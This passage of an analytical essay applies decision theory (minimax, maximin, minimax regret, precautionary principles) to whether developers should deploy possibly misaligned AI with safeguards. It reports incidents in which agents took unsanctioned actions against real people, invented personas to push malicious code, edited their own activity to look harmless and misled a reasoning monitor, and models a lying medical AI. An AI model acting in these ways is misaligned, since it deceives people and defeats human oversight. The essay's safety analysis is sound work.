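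Let q be the chance that a misaligned model searches successfully, and suppose that otherwise it blunders at random. With the safeguard in place, the expected loss from a misaligned model is:

10,000 × [q + (1 − q) × 1%]

The loss of 2,000 in the payoff table corresponds to a q of about 19%. If q were 50%, the loss would be 5,050. If q were 100%, the developer would have given up 5 units for a safeguard that prevented nothing.

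Assuming the worst about a model does not always justify safeguards. If a misaligned model always finds the gap in a safeguard, that safeguard is useless, and the developer can only trust the model or not use it. A weaker assumption does support safeguards, namely that a misaligned model will search for gaps as well as its limited abilities allow.

Some safeguards also work without closing every route. Limiting what the model can reach reduces the harm it can do through any route. If the limit caps the harm at 2,000, the loss is at most 2,000 even when q is 100%.

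Random error is more dangerous than the 99% figure suggests if one success can do all the damage. A model that blunders at random 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once.

### The minimax theorem

A small game shows when planning for the worst case is right. Each day, reviewers can closely check only one of two parts of a model's work. An unchecked harmful action does 9 units of damage in part A and 3 in part B. The reviewers prevent all damage in the part they check. The model can base its choice on how often the reviewers check each part, but not on which part they will check that day.

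If the reviewers check A with probability x, harm in A costs 9(1 − x) on average and harm in B costs 3x. A model that wants to do as much damage as possible will choose whichever is larger. The reviewers therefore do best to make the two equal:

9(1 − x) = 3x

x = 3/4

The expected loss is then 2.25 wherever the model strikes. If the model strikes in A a quarter of the time and in B the rest of the time, the expected loss is also 2.25, whatever the reviewers do.

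John von Neumann proved in 1928 that this always happens when two sides have exactly opposed aims, each has a finite number of options and both may choose at random. If L is the expected loss, x the defender's strategy and y the opponent's, then:

min over x of max over y of L(x, y) = max over y of min over x of L(x, y)

The left side is the lowest loss the defender can guarantee, and the right side is the highest loss the opponent can force. Because they are equal, a defender who minimises the worst-case loss could not do better with another strategy against a competent opponent, who can be expected to cause that worst case.

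That argument fails without opposed aims. Suppose the harm comes from honest mistakes, which fall equally often in A and B. Reviewers who check A every day would then lose 1.5 on average, while those who use the cautious mixture would still lose 2.25. But if the model turns out to be an opponent, it will strike in B every time, and reviewers who always check A will lose 3.

### Hodges and Lehmann's compromise

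The reviewers may not know whether they face an opponent. Hodges and Lehmann (1952), in *The use of Previous Experience in Reaching Statistical Decisions*, proposed a compromise for statisticians with a similar problem. The statistician first limits how far the worst expected loss may rise above the lowest level that any procedure can guarantee. The statistician then chooses the procedure within that limit that has the lowest average loss, using probabilities guessed from past experience.

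In the game, the lowest worst-case loss is 2.25. If the reviewers accept a worst-case loss of 2.5, they can check A on five days out of six, which reduces the average loss due to honest mistakes from 2.25 to 2.

The compromise can also take the form of a weighted sum, which the decision maker tries to make as small as possible:

(1 − p) × loss from ordinary behaviour + p × loss from the worst behaviour

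If the chance that the model is an opponent is p, checking A every day scores 1.5(1 − p) + 3p, and the cautious mixture scores 2.25. Lower scores are better, so checking A every day is better when p is below one half.

The weighted sum lets a developer believe that a model is probably fine and still plan for the worst if it isn't. It is expected value, except that the developer fills in the misaligned column with the worst behaviour instead of an estimate of typical behaviour. The version with a limit is easier to use when nobody agrees on p, because the developer only has to decide how much extra loss would be tolerable.

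### How much to rely on an AI that may be a friend or a foe

In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) apply this kind of weighting to an AI that advises on medical treatment. A designer, such as a hospital, knows from past data what share of patients need a risky treatment. The designer gains 1 for treating a patient who needs it, loses 1 for treating one who doesn't, and gets 0 for leaving a patient untreated.

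The designer can give the AI extra information about the patients, such as how their symptoms vary over time, without knowing how that information relates to the need for treatment. The AI reports the relationship, and the designer treats every group in which, according to the report, at least half the patients need treatment. An aligned AI reports truthfully, while a misaligned one chooses the most harmful report that agrees with the past data, because the designer would catch a report that didn't.

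Suppose 40% of patients need treatment and the extra information splits all patients into groups of 40% and 60%. At best, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment, the AI reports this, and the designer gains 0.4 per patient. At worst, the split is the same but the AI falsely reports that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment and that two thirds of the larger group do. Two thirds of 60% is 40%, so the report fits the past data. The designer then treats the whole larger group, none of whom need it, and loses 0.6 per patient.

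With less information, the AI can do less good and less harm. Fudenberg and Liang plot the best-case payoff of each choice against its worst-case payoff. The efficient frontier consists of the choices where the designer can't improve one without making the other worse. In this example it runs between three points:

| Point | What the AI can influence | Worst case | Best case | Best choice when the weight on the worst case is |
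|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | Everyone's treatment | −0.6 | 0.4 | Below 1/3 |
| Hedge | The treatment of about 20% of patients | −0.2 | 0.2 | Between 1/3 and 1/2 |
| Distrust | Nothing | 0 | 0 | Above 1/2 |

At the hedge point, the designer gives the AI information that singles out just under 20% of patients. The AI can't get the others treated, because it would have to report that at least half of them need treatment. The designer knows this is false, since it would be more than 40% of all patients. Moving from distrust to hedge gains 0.2 in the best case and loses 0.2 in the worst. Moving on to trust gains another 0.2 but loses 0.4, so it requires more confidence in the AI.

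When patients fall into several subgroups, the designer reduces reliance on the AI in one subgroup at a time as the weight on the worst case rises. Fudenberg and Liang give the example of one subgroup where 65% need treatment and another where 52% do. By their formula, the designer starts hedging in the 65% subgroup when the weight reaches 12.5%, which limits the AI's influence to 30% of those patients. In the 52% subgroup, hedging would limit the AI's influence to just 4% of patients and give up nearly all of its benefit, so the designer waits until the weight reaches about 48%. Once the weight exceeds 50%, the designer stops using the AI altogether.

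The weight on the worst case can be read as the probability that the AI is misaligned, so 50% may look like a very high threshold for giving up on the AI. It is that high because a wrong treatment does exactly as much harm as a right one does good. If the possible harm is h times the possible benefit, the threshold for an all-or-nothing choice is 1/(1 + h). With h at 100, as in the running example, this gives the familiar 0.99% limit for deploying without safeguards.

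Fudenberg and Liang also let the designer limit how much the extra information could reveal. Suppose 30% of patients need treatment. A designer who gives the two cases equal weight should still use the AI to single out about 16% of patients. The designer does this by choosing information that can prove a patient needs treatment but can never prove a patient doesn't. A lying AI then does less damage, because some of the patients it wrongly singles out will need treatment anyway.

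For AI safeguards, it is useful that the designer never has to predict what a misaligned AI will do. The designer limits the share of decisions that the AI can affect, as limits on access do. But the model includes only an AI that is perfectly aligned and one that knows everything and wants the designer to fail. The misaligned AIs that people have studied fall between the two, and Fudenberg and Liang leave partial alignment to later work.

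### How misaligned models have behaved

Planning for a perfect opponent wastes effort if misaligned models are usually clumsy or half-hearted. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) give the best evidence for this view in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They had models attempt each task many times, usually at least 30, and split the errors into bias and variance. The error is all bias when a model gives the same wrong answer every time, and much of it is variance when the answers are scattered.

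Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science questions, coding and safety questions. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. The researchers expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

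Ordinary checks work well against scattered errors. Averaging several answers from o4-mini reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers but left the bias unchanged. A second opinion therefore does little about a model that consistently pursues the wrong aim.

I would be slow to apply this to the models of late 2026, though.

The tasks had clear right answers, and the researchers believe the training goals behind them were sound. When a training goal is wrong, they expect consistent errors to dominate as models become more capable.

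The incidents of 2026 show steadier behaviour. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a security exercise it ran 122 times across seven models, with internet access on and some of the developers' safeguards off. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press for its approval. A human maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no resulting harm.

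The institute concludes that the agent did all this to finish its task. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone, but deception was one of the methods it found as it kept looking for a way to finish. This is close to Arbital's description of a hard search that strains a design without any hostility.

Anthropic (2026) reached a similar conclusion about four other incidents, in which its models broke into real systems during security tests. It found that the models were reckless and tended to interpret evidence in whatever way let them continue the task, but it found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight. In a simulated version of the worst incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

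Anthropic later replayed the institute's incident from one point in the record. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models. Errors this consistent are mostly bias, as Hägele and colleagues use the term. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026) reports that the attack rate did not fall when the institute told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test.

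There is less evidence of models that set out to harm their developers. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed sabotage of research in four frontier models, though refusals were frequent. As far as OpenAI could tell, GPT-6 Astra's poor work on safety research reflected a lack of effort more than hostility.

However, half-hearted misalignment can still get past a safeguard, as Astra's mostly did. One of Anthropic's monitors reads a model's reasoning afterwards. Anthropic found that this monitor would have missed the worst of its four incidents, because Mythos 5's reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated. In the institute's exercise, an agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless after someone challenged it. Known incidents are also a biased sample, since a model that hid its misbehaviour well would not be among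 them.

The evidence therefore supports planning for a persistent model that searches for gaps, but does so less skilfully than a perfect opponent would. How much its clumsiness helps depends on what happens after a failed attempt. Suppose a model tries the 100 routes in random order, and each blocked attempt has a chance a of leading someone to stop it for good. Its chance of reaching the open route is:

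[1 − (1 − a)^100] / (100a)

The model gets through 2% of the time if a is 50%, and about 20% of the time if a is 5%. The second figure matches the share of harm that gets past the safeguards in the payoff table. If nobody responds to blocked attempts, the model always gets through. In the institute's exercise, the unsanctioned behaviour took place between July 25 and 28, and nobody was watching the runs live. Once general security monitoring raised an alert on the 28th, staff ended every run within an hour.

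## Does maximin support safeguards or a refusal to deploy?

A developer who builds safeguards to withstand a persistent model assumes the worst about how that model will behave. Maximin extends worst-case reasoning to the whole decision, so a developer who follows it compares the options only by their worst outcomes.

The statistician Abraham Wald established the rule in decision theory. In *Statistical Decision Functions*, Wald (1950) counted losses instead of gains, so he called the rule minimax. It selects the procedure whose largest expected loss is smallest. He thought this seemed reasonable, in general, when the probabilities of the possible states of the world do not exist or the experimenter does not know them.

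Wald described the experimenter as playing a game against Nature. Von Neumann's minimax theorem assumes an opponent who wants the other player to lose, and Wald conceded that "we can hardly say" this about Nature. He argued only that, since the experimenter does not know what Nature has chosen, it is "perhaps not unreasonable" to behave as if Nature wanted to do harm.

### The verdict in the running example

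The worst outcome is −10,000 for deploying without safeguards, −2,000 for deploying with them and 0 for not deploying. A developer who follows maximin therefore doesn't deploy. The choice is the same whether the chance of misalignment is 10%, 0.01% or one in a billion, as long as the table includes misalignment as a possibility.

Wald proved that, under fairly general conditions, a minimax choice also has the best expected value for someone who believes the least favourable probabilities. In the example, the least favourable probabilities of misalignment are those above 4.5%, because the developer then can't do better than 0. So whatever the evidence, a developer who follows maximin acts as if the chance of misalignment were at least 4.5%.

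Better safeguards don't change the decision either. Suppose engineers improve them until a misaligned model can do only 1 unit of harm. The developer would still hold back, giving up 95 units to avoid a possible loss of 1. Guarded deployment would tie with holding back only if the safeguards prevented all harm.

If the developer is going to deploy anyway, maximin favours safeguards, since a worst case of −2,000 is better than one of −10,000. But maximin ranks not deploying highest.

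### Adding a less careful rival

Holding back is safe in the table only because nothing else happens when the developer waits. Suppose a less careful rival may release a similar model first, causing 3,000 units of harm if the developer holds back. If the developer deploys, the rival makes no difference, and the payoffs are the same as for an aligned model.

| Option | Model aligned | Model misaligned and undetected | Less careful rival goes first | Worst outcome |
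|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy bare | 100 | −10,000 | 100 | −10,000 |
| Deploy guarded | 95 | −2,000 | 95 | −2,000 |
| Hold back | 0 | 0 | −3,000 | −3,000 |

Now maximin picks guarded deployment. If the rival would do only 1,900 units of harm, maximin picks holding back again. The likelihood of the rival again does not affect the choice, so a rival with a one in a million chance of appearing has the same effect as one who has already announced a release date.

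A developer who uses expected value would react more gradually. If r is the chance that the rival goes first, holding back is worth −3,000r. When the chance of misalignment is 10%, deploying with safeguards is worth −114.5, so holding back is better if r is below about 3.8%.

Maximin's answer can also change without a new danger being added to the table. The figure of −2,000 is an average that includes a roughly 19% chance that a misaligned model finds a gap and does the full 10,000 units of damage. If the developer splits the column for a misaligned model into "safeguards hold" and "safeguards fail", the worst outcome of deploying with safeguards becomes −10,000. Maximin then favors holding back again, even with the rival in the table. The split doesn't change expected value, because each outcome is still weighted by its probability.

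Wald's method would allow the average, because it minimises the largest *expected* loss, averaging over chance events within each state. But the rule doesn't specify which unknowns are chance events and which are separate states. Someone who wants to deploy can list a reckless rival as a state, and someone who doesn't can list a total failure of the safeguards. Maximin can't settle their disagreement until they agree on which states to include.

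### Rawls's conditions

The best-known use of maximin is in political philosophy. Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, asks which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own place in it. He argues that they would follow maximin and choose principles that protect whoever ends up worst off.

Rawls did not recommend the rule for everyday use. It is clearly not, he writes, a suitable guide to choices under uncertainty in general. Borrowing from the economist William Fellner, he names three features of a situation that make it plausible:

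- Knowledge of the probabilities is impossible, or at best extremely insecure.
- The person choosing cares very little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The rejected options have outcomes that one can hardly accept.

These features are most persuasive together. Rawls also gives an example of how the rule can go wrong. One option yields either 0 or n, and the other yields either 1/n or 1. Maximin always favours the second option, because its worst outcome, 1/n, is better than 0. When n is 1,000, a person following the rule gives up a chance at 1,000 to be sure of at least a thousandth. Rawls agrees that this becomes irrational at some point, but answers that such extreme trade-offs do not arise in the design of a just society. They can easily arise in AI safety, as when the developer gives up 95 units to avoid a possible loss of 1.

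*A core precautionary principle* (Gardiner 2006) proposes that environmental policymakers should take precautions against the worst case when all three of these conditions hold. In an example that Sunstein quotes, one option leads to either getting $100 or being shot, and the other to either getting $50 or a slap on the wrist. Most people would take the second if they had no idea of the odds. But the first might look better if the chance of being shot were one in ten million and the slap were nearly certain.

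Gardiner adds that the outcomes must be realistic in some appropriate sense, so that only credible threats count. Hopster, who defends a version of the precautionary principle for climate policy, says that everyone working on the principle seems to agree on this. This requirement would also help with the table of states by excluding dangers that someone has merely imagined.

However, Sunstein points out that calling a threat unrealistic already means judging its probability to be very low, while the rule is supposed to be for cases where nobody knows the probabilities. He thinks Gardiner must mean that we can sometimes tell that a probability is trivial without being able to say anything more precise. That reading seems workable, but it makes the cut-off matter a great deal, because a threat just above it can determine the choice while one just below it is ignored.

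*There is no core to precaution* (2009), a reply to Gardiner, questions whether any single principle matches people's intuitions about precaution, even in the standard environmental cases. It instead proposes a handful of precautionary practices and argues that they can't be ranked from weak to strong.

### Does advanced AI meet the conditions?

Undetected misalignment is realistic enough to pass Gardiner's test. GPT-6 Astra had a fault that its tests missed, and Mythos 5 attacked a real software project. Severe harm on the scale of −10,000 has no such precedent, so including it has to be justified by argument. The careless rival also seems credible, since several companies are building frontier models and some take less care than others.

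The condition that there are no reliable probabilities is largely met, since published estimates vary enormously and none is for a single model. This uncertainty matters mainly for the choice between deploying with safeguards and not deploying, because safeguards that sacrifice little are worthwhile at most of the probabilities that people defend.

Whether the outcomes are ones people could hardly accept depends on what the numbers stand for. If −10,000 includes mass deaths, the condition holds for deploying without safeguards. It also holds for deploying with safeguards if their failure can let all that harm through. But Rawls assumes that maximin leads to a satisfactory minimum, and holding back doesn't guarantee one when the table includes a reckless rival.

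The remaining condition, that the chooser cares little for further gains, is the hardest to meet. Sunstein says that eliminating AI's worst cases would also mean losing "extraordinary gains" in money, health, safety and more. A patient whose disease a new model could help cure does not already have a satisfactory minimum, and has good reason to want more than they would get if the model were held back.

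The condition does hold for the narrower choice between deploying with safeguards and deploying without them. A developer who has decided to deploy gives up only 5 units out of 100 by adding safeguards, and few people would care much about those 5 units next to a possible 8,000 units of extra harm. Gardiner similarly argued that climate change met the condition because the costs of stabilising emissions, though large, were said to be manageable within the world economy. A 5% loss is manageable in this sense, unlike the loss of everything the model could do.

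Someone could object that a new model usually replaces an older one that already does much of the same work. If the older model is worth 90 units to its users, they lose only about 10 when the new one is held back, and satisfied users might well care little about that loss. This is a good reason to use different payoffs for a modest upgrade, because the 0 for holding back in the running example assumes that users have no substitute.

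So Rawls's conditions support deploying with safeguards over deploying without them, but they support refusing to deploy only where the benefits of deployment are small or easy to get another way. They come much closer to ordinary judgement than plain maximin does, mostly because they take into account what is lost by being cautious.

### Harsanyi's objection

*Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (Harsanyi, 1975) uses a choice between two jobs as its main example against maximin. Suppose you live in New York and can take either a dull, badly paid job there or an excellent one in Chicago, but you would have to fly to Chicago and the plane might crash. Because the worst outcome of going is death and the worst outcome of staying is a poor job, under maximin you must stay, however unlikely a crash and however good the Chicago job. By the same logic, you could never cross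 a street or drive over a bridge.

John Harsanyi, an economist, thought maximin's underlying fault was that it is discontinuous. As the probability of a disaster approaches zero, so should the disaster's influence on a sensible decision. Under maximin, the disaster keeps its full influence until its probability reaches zero, then loses it all at once. Evidence therefore has almost no value to the developer. Researchers could spend ten years reducing the chance of misalignment from 3% to one in a million, and maximin would still rule out deployment.

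Harsanyi accepted that maximin sometimes gives sensible advice, but he argued that it does so only when the option it recommends has the highest expected value or close to it. Whenever the two rules differ widely, he thought expected value was the reasonable one to follow.

An illustration that Rawls uses to explain maximin fits this claim. There are three decisions and three possible circumstances, and the payoffs are in hundreds of dollars:

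| Decision | First circumstance | Second circumstance | Third circumstance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −7 | 8 | 12 |
| B | −8 | 7 | 14 |
| C | 5 | 6 | 8 |

Maximin picks C, which guarantees at least $500. If the three circumstances are equally likely, C also has the highest average, about $633 compared with $433 for each of the others. The table therefore illustrates the rule well but gives no reason to prefer it to expected value.

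Rawls warned that counterexamples may show only that a theory is wrong somewhere, as all theories presumably are. Harsanyi replied that this is no defence when the counterexamples challenge a theory's most basic principle, and that two theories can be compared only where they disagree.

Harsanyi's examples are less decisive against maximin when it is used only for unknown probabilities. People know from experience that plane crashes are rare and roughly how dangerous it is to cross a street. Rawls would not recommend maximin in either case, because he reserves it for situations where the probabilities are unknown. A frontier model has no comparable record from which to estimate its risk. Harsanyi would answer that people should assign that risk a probability anyway. The disagreement is then about whether such a probability means anything.

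### Sunstein's replies to the critics

Sunstein considers four objections to using maximin under Knightian uncertainty. Two of them are more about whether and how often such uncertainty occurs than about maximin itself. He rejects the claim that it doesn't exist but largely accepts that it is rare.

Another objection is that the rule is trivial. If people can remove an uncertain danger of catastrophe for $1, they should obviously pay, and they don't need a theory to justify it. Rawls's condition that people care little for gains seems to limit maximin to cases like this. Sunstein considers this the weakest of the four objections and answers that real precautions rarely demand so little. In a pandemic, for example, eliminating every worst case might require people to stay at home day after day. Defenders could drop the condition and apply maximin even when it requires large sacrifices, but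 he says this is not obviously right.

AI safeguards fall somewhere between these cases. Their cost of five units is more than a token amount, and companies do argue about costs of that size. A rule that requires safeguards is therefore not quite trivial, even if most people would reach the same conclusion without it.

Many economists also object that maximin makes sense only for people with infinite risk aversion. Someone who is merely cautious would accept a tiny risk of disaster for a large enough gain. In Sunstein's example, one option has a 99.9999% chance of great wealth and welfare and a 0.0001% chance of a terrible outcome. The other has a 60% chance of a very bad outcome and a 40% chance of one just short of terrible. Maximin favours the second option, which looks absurd.

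Sunstein calls this standard challenge wrong. Risk aversion describes how someone responds to known odds, and the example is absurd because it states the odds. Under Knightian uncertainty there are no known odds, so nobody can say that a person who avoids the terrible outcome has turned down a favourable bet. The challenge works only if people always have probabilities in mind and their choices reveal them. This is Friedman and Savage's view, which Sunstein rejects.

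Sunstein accepts that the charge against maximin can succeed when the uncertainty is bounded. Suppose the developer knows only that the chance of misalignment lies between 0.02% and 0.05%. Deploying with safeguards is then worth about 94 units at either end of the range, so a developer who still refuses to deploy gives up a great deal to avoid a risk they know is small. Since Sunstein thinks most regulatory problems have at least rough bounds, his reply protects maximin mainly in cases he considers exotic, though he adds that we now face some of them.

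He proposes asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what people lose by avoiding it. Suppose a new technology could bring $2 billion a year in net benefits at best and a net loss of $10 million at worst, compared with a ban. Maximin would require a ban, but a regulator who can easily bear a $10 million loss has reason to allow the technology.

Adding safeguards to a deployed model improves the worst case by 8,000 units and gives up 5, a ratio of 1,600 to 1. Moving from guarded deployment to holding the model back improves it by 2,000 and gives up 95, or about 21 to 1. Sunstein's test strongly favours the safeguards, but it doesn't settle whether 21 to 1 is enough to justify holding the model back. He admits that the hardest cases require judgement that decision theory can't supply, and he warns that a society applying maximin to many hazards at once could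 impoverish itself.

In experiments that Sunstein cites, most people asked to choose a principle for distributing goods preferred to maximise the average as long as nobody fell below a decent minimum, rather than follow maximin or maximise the average alone. He thinks something similar would be sensible for risks. If the developer refuses to accept any outcome below −2,500, it must rule out bare deployment and choose between the other two options by expected value. A minimum of −1,000 would rule out guarded deployment too.

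### The worst probability in a range

Sunstein's test uses no probabilities. A developer who can give a range for p can use that range and still be cautious about where in it the true value lies. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986) set out a rule that does this in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, published as a journal article in 1989.

Daniel Ellsberg proposed an experiment in 1961 with two urns. Urn A holds 50 black balls and 50 red ones. Urn B holds 100 black and red balls, but you aren't told how many are black. You win $100 if you correctly bet on the colour of a ball drawn from one of the urns. Many people don't care which colour they bet on, but they prefer to bet on urn A.

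No single probability can explain this. If you prefer urn A when betting on black, you must think that urn B's chance of black is below 50%, and if you also prefer urn A when betting on red, you must think the same about red. But urn B's chances of black and red have to add up to 100%.

Gilboa and Schmeidler explain the choice by supposing that people consider a whole set of probabilities for urn B and judge each bet by the least favourable one. For the developer, an option's value is:

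min over p in the range of [(1 − p) × payoff if aligned + p × payoff if misaligned]

The developer picks the option with the highest minimum value over the range of p. Both forms of deployment lose value as p rises, so they are worth least at the top of the range. Holding back is worth 0 whatever p is.

| Range for p | Deploy bare | Deploy guarded | Hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 3% | −203 | 32 | 0 |
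| 0.1% to 10% | −910 | −114.5 | 0 |
| 0% to 100% | −10,000 | −2,000 | 0 |

With a probability range of 0.1% to 3%, guarded deployment is the better choice under this rule. With an upper bound of 10%, holding back is better. The choice switches when the upper bound reaches 4.5%, the same threshold as before. The rule is equivalent to ordinary maximin when the range covers every possible probability, and to ordinary expected value when the range is a single number.

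The rule also rests on assumptions about preferences. The most distinctive, uncertainty aversion, says that if you are indifferent between two bets, a mixture of them must be at least as good. For example, tossing a coin to decide which colour to bet on in urn B protects you from not knowing what the urn contains, because you win half the time whatever is in it. Another says that mixing each of two options with the same sure outcome, in the same proportion, should not change which one you prefer. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that people whose preferences meet these and a few more standard requirements choose as if they were using the rule with some set of probabilities.

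The proof doesn't include a method for choosing the range of probabilities, which matters because the maximin decision depends only on the top of the range. Suppose one adviser estimates the probability at 0.1% and another at 10%. A developer who uses expected value holds back only if the second adviser gets a weight of more than about 45%, while one who uses maximin holds back if they take the second adviser seriously at all.

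*Objective and Subjective Rationality* draws a distinction that helps show how much a choice depends on pessimism. It defines a choice as objectively rational if its expected value is at least as high as the alternative's under every probability in the set, and as subjectively rational if its minimum expected value is at least as high as the alternative's minimum. If the probability of misalignment is between 0.1% and 3%, guarded deployment beats both other options at every probability, so even an optimist would choose it. If the upper bound is 10%, guarded deployment still beats deployment without safeguards at every probability. Holding back beats guarded deployment only above 4.5%, so the choice to hold back depends on caution about which probability is right.

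### Caution when the probability is known

Doubt about the probabilities is only one reason to emphasize bad outcomes. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes this doubt from risk avoidance, which means giving worse outcomes more weight even when their probabilities are clear.

Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, defends a version of this. A person starts from an option's worst outcome and adds the possible improvement, weighted by a function of its probability. A cautious person might square the probability, so that an improvement with a 90% chance gets a weight of 81%. For deploying guarded, this gives:

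−2,000 + 2,095 × (1 − p)²

When p is 1%, the option is worth about 53, compared with an expected value of 74. Safeguards become worthwhile at a probability of about 0.03%, and holding back becomes best at about 2.3%. Both thresholds are about half what they were under expected value. The developer is more careful, but the worst case doesn't decide everything, and better safeguards still make a difference.

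Buchak also argues that people who choose for others should lean towards caution. If we don't know someone's attitude to risk, we should presume that they would accept a risk only if every reasonable person would. A developer's choice can harm many people who never agreed to it, so the argument has some force here. How much extra caution it requires depends on what counts as reasonable, and squaring the probabilities is only an example.

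### Minimax regret

*The Harsanyi-Rawls Debate* (2021) lists both maximin and minimax regret, which Savage proposed, among the standard rules for choosing without probabilities. An option's regret in a given state is how much less it yields than the best option would have yielded in that state. Under this rule, the developer picks the option whose largest regret across all states is smallest.

If the model is aligned, deploying bare would have been best, at 100. If it is misaligned, holding back would have been best, at 0. This gives the following regrets:

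| Option | Model aligned | Model misaligned | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy bare | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Deploy guarded, 80% of loss averted | 5 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Deploy guarded, 99.5% of loss averted | 5 | 50 | 50 |
| Hold back | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Under minimax regret, the developer holds back with the safeguards in the running example, which avert 80% of the loss. If they averted 99.5%, the largest regret from deploying with them would fall to 50, below the 100 for holding back, so the developer would deploy. The decision changes at 99%. Under maximin, the developer would still hold back at 99.5%, because the worst outcome of deploying, −50, is worse than the 0 from holding back. Minimax regret counts the benefit lost by not deploying a good model, so better safeguards can change the decision.

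But 99% is a demanding standard, and no published evidence shows that monitoring and access limits achieve it against a model that looks for gaps. The rule is this strict because it ignores how likely misalignment is. Measuring regret in expected value across a range of probabilities is a different calculation and can give a different answer. The result also depends on which states are listed. If the table includes the careless rival, the largest regret from holding back is 3,100, and guarded deployment has the smaller maximum regret even when the safeguards avert only 80%.

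Minimax regret can also depend on options that the developer would never take. Suppose the safeguards let through 97 units of harm. Deploying with safeguards then has a maximum regret of 97, and holding back has a maximum regret of 100, so the developer deploys with safeguards. Now suppose a law bans deployment without safeguards. Deploying with safeguards is then the best option if the model is aligned, so the maximum regret from holding back falls from 100 to 95. This is below 97, so the developer now holds back, even though the ban removed only an option that the developer had already rejected.

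## What does the precautionary principle require?

Governments often appeal to the precautionary principle when they restrict a product before anyone has proved it harmful. Unlike maximin and minimax regret, the principle came from environmental law, where officials had to make decisions about chemicals and pollution while scientists still disagreed. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) traces it to the 1980s and lists treaties on climate, the oceans and biodiversity that now recognise it.

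### Harm, knowledge and remedy

The philosopher Neil Manson (2002), in *Formulating the Precautionary Principle*, found that the principle's many wordings share three parts. The harm condition specifies what kind of damage matters, the knowledge condition specifies how strong the evidence must be that an activity could cause it, and the remedy specifies what decision makers should do when an activity meets both conditions.

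The 1992 Rio Declaration contains the best-known weak version of the precautionary principle. Where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, governments may not use scientific uncertainty as a reason "for postponing cost-effective measures". The World Charter for Nature, a 1982 UN General Assembly resolution, is much stronger: "where potential adverse effects are not fully understood, the activities should not proceed". Under this wording, anyone proposing an activity must first show that it is safe.

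Under the weak version, the developer in the running example can't skip the safeguards on the ground that nobody has proved the model is misaligned. But nothing in the Rio wording stops the developer from skipping them because it estimates the chance of misalignment at 0.01%. The term "cost-effective" doesn't determine whether the safeguards are required either, because it normally means the cheapest way to reach a goal, and someone has to choose the goal first.

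The strong version requires the developer not to proceed. Taken literally, the Charter's wording would block every frontier model, with or without safeguards, because nobody fully understands any of them. As with maximin, the probability of misalignment makes no difference.

Many possible versions lie in between, and the result then depends on how people fill in Manson's three parts. Suppose a rule forbids any option that could plausibly cause more than a certain amount of harm:

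| Limit on harm | Options ruled out | Options left |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Deploy bare, deploy guarded | Hold back |
| 5,000 | Deploy bare | Deploy guarded, hold back |
| 10,000 | None | All three |

The developer also has to decide which cases to count and what "plausibly" means. As with maximin, treating a total failure of the safeguards as a separate case raises the figure for guarded deployment from 2,000 to 10,000. If "plausibly" means a chance of at least 1%, a developer who puts the chance of misalignment at 0.5% may deploy without safeguards. Gardiner's version of the principle, which borrows Rawls's conditions for maximin, is one attempt to settle these questions.

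### Sunstein's paralysis argument

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Sunstein argues that the strong version of the principle is worse than overcautious because it gives no guidance. He writes that it threatens to be paralysing, "forbidding regulation, inaction, and every step in between". Precautions carry risks too, and nobody can prove that they are harmless. Phillips-Robins applies the argument to AI, which might design cures for the worst diseases or might destroy humanity. A regulator who must avoid every possible catastrophe can neither allow AI nor ban it.

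The careless rival from the discussion of maximin produces the same deadlock. If the developer holds back and the rival goes first, the harm is 3,000 units, so a rule that forbids any option that could cause more than 1,000 rules out all three.

A defender could reply that the principle restricts only activities, and that holding back the model isn't an activity. This avoids the contradiction, but only by ignoring the harm that people fail to prevent. If someone dies of a disease that the model would have helped cure, the death is just as bad for them even though the developer did nothing.

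Sunstein thinks the principle is popular because people notice some risks and overlook others, which makes it seem to point in one direction. His criticism has little force against the weak version, which allows a developer any option it can justify with a better reason than scientific uncertainty. He also proposes a narrower rule, the Anti-Catastrophe Principle, for potentially catastrophic risks whose probabilities nobody can estimate.

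### Peterson's proofs

In *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2006), the philosopher Martin Peterson gave two proofs meant to show that the principle is inconsistent with other things that sensible people believe. Stewart rebuilds both proofs from weaker assumptions in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (2024).

In the first proof, the precautionary principle has two clauses. The first is to prefer the option that is less likely to end in catastrophe, and the second is to treat two options as equally good if they are equally likely to end in one. Suppose each of two models has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the first model causes one, it kills a thousand people nine times out of ten and a million people the tenth time. If the second causes one, it kills a thousand people one time out of ten and a million people the other nine. Under the principle, the two models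 are equally good. But other things being equal, it is better for a worse outcome to be less likely, so the first model must be better. Stewart acknowledges that advocates can avoid this proof by dropping the second clause.

The second proof is harder to escape because it uses a much more modest version of the principle. That version applies only when the two possible catastrophes are equally bad, neither is negligibly unlikely, and one option is sufficiently more likely than the other to lead to catastrophe. You must then reject the riskier option. Here is an example:

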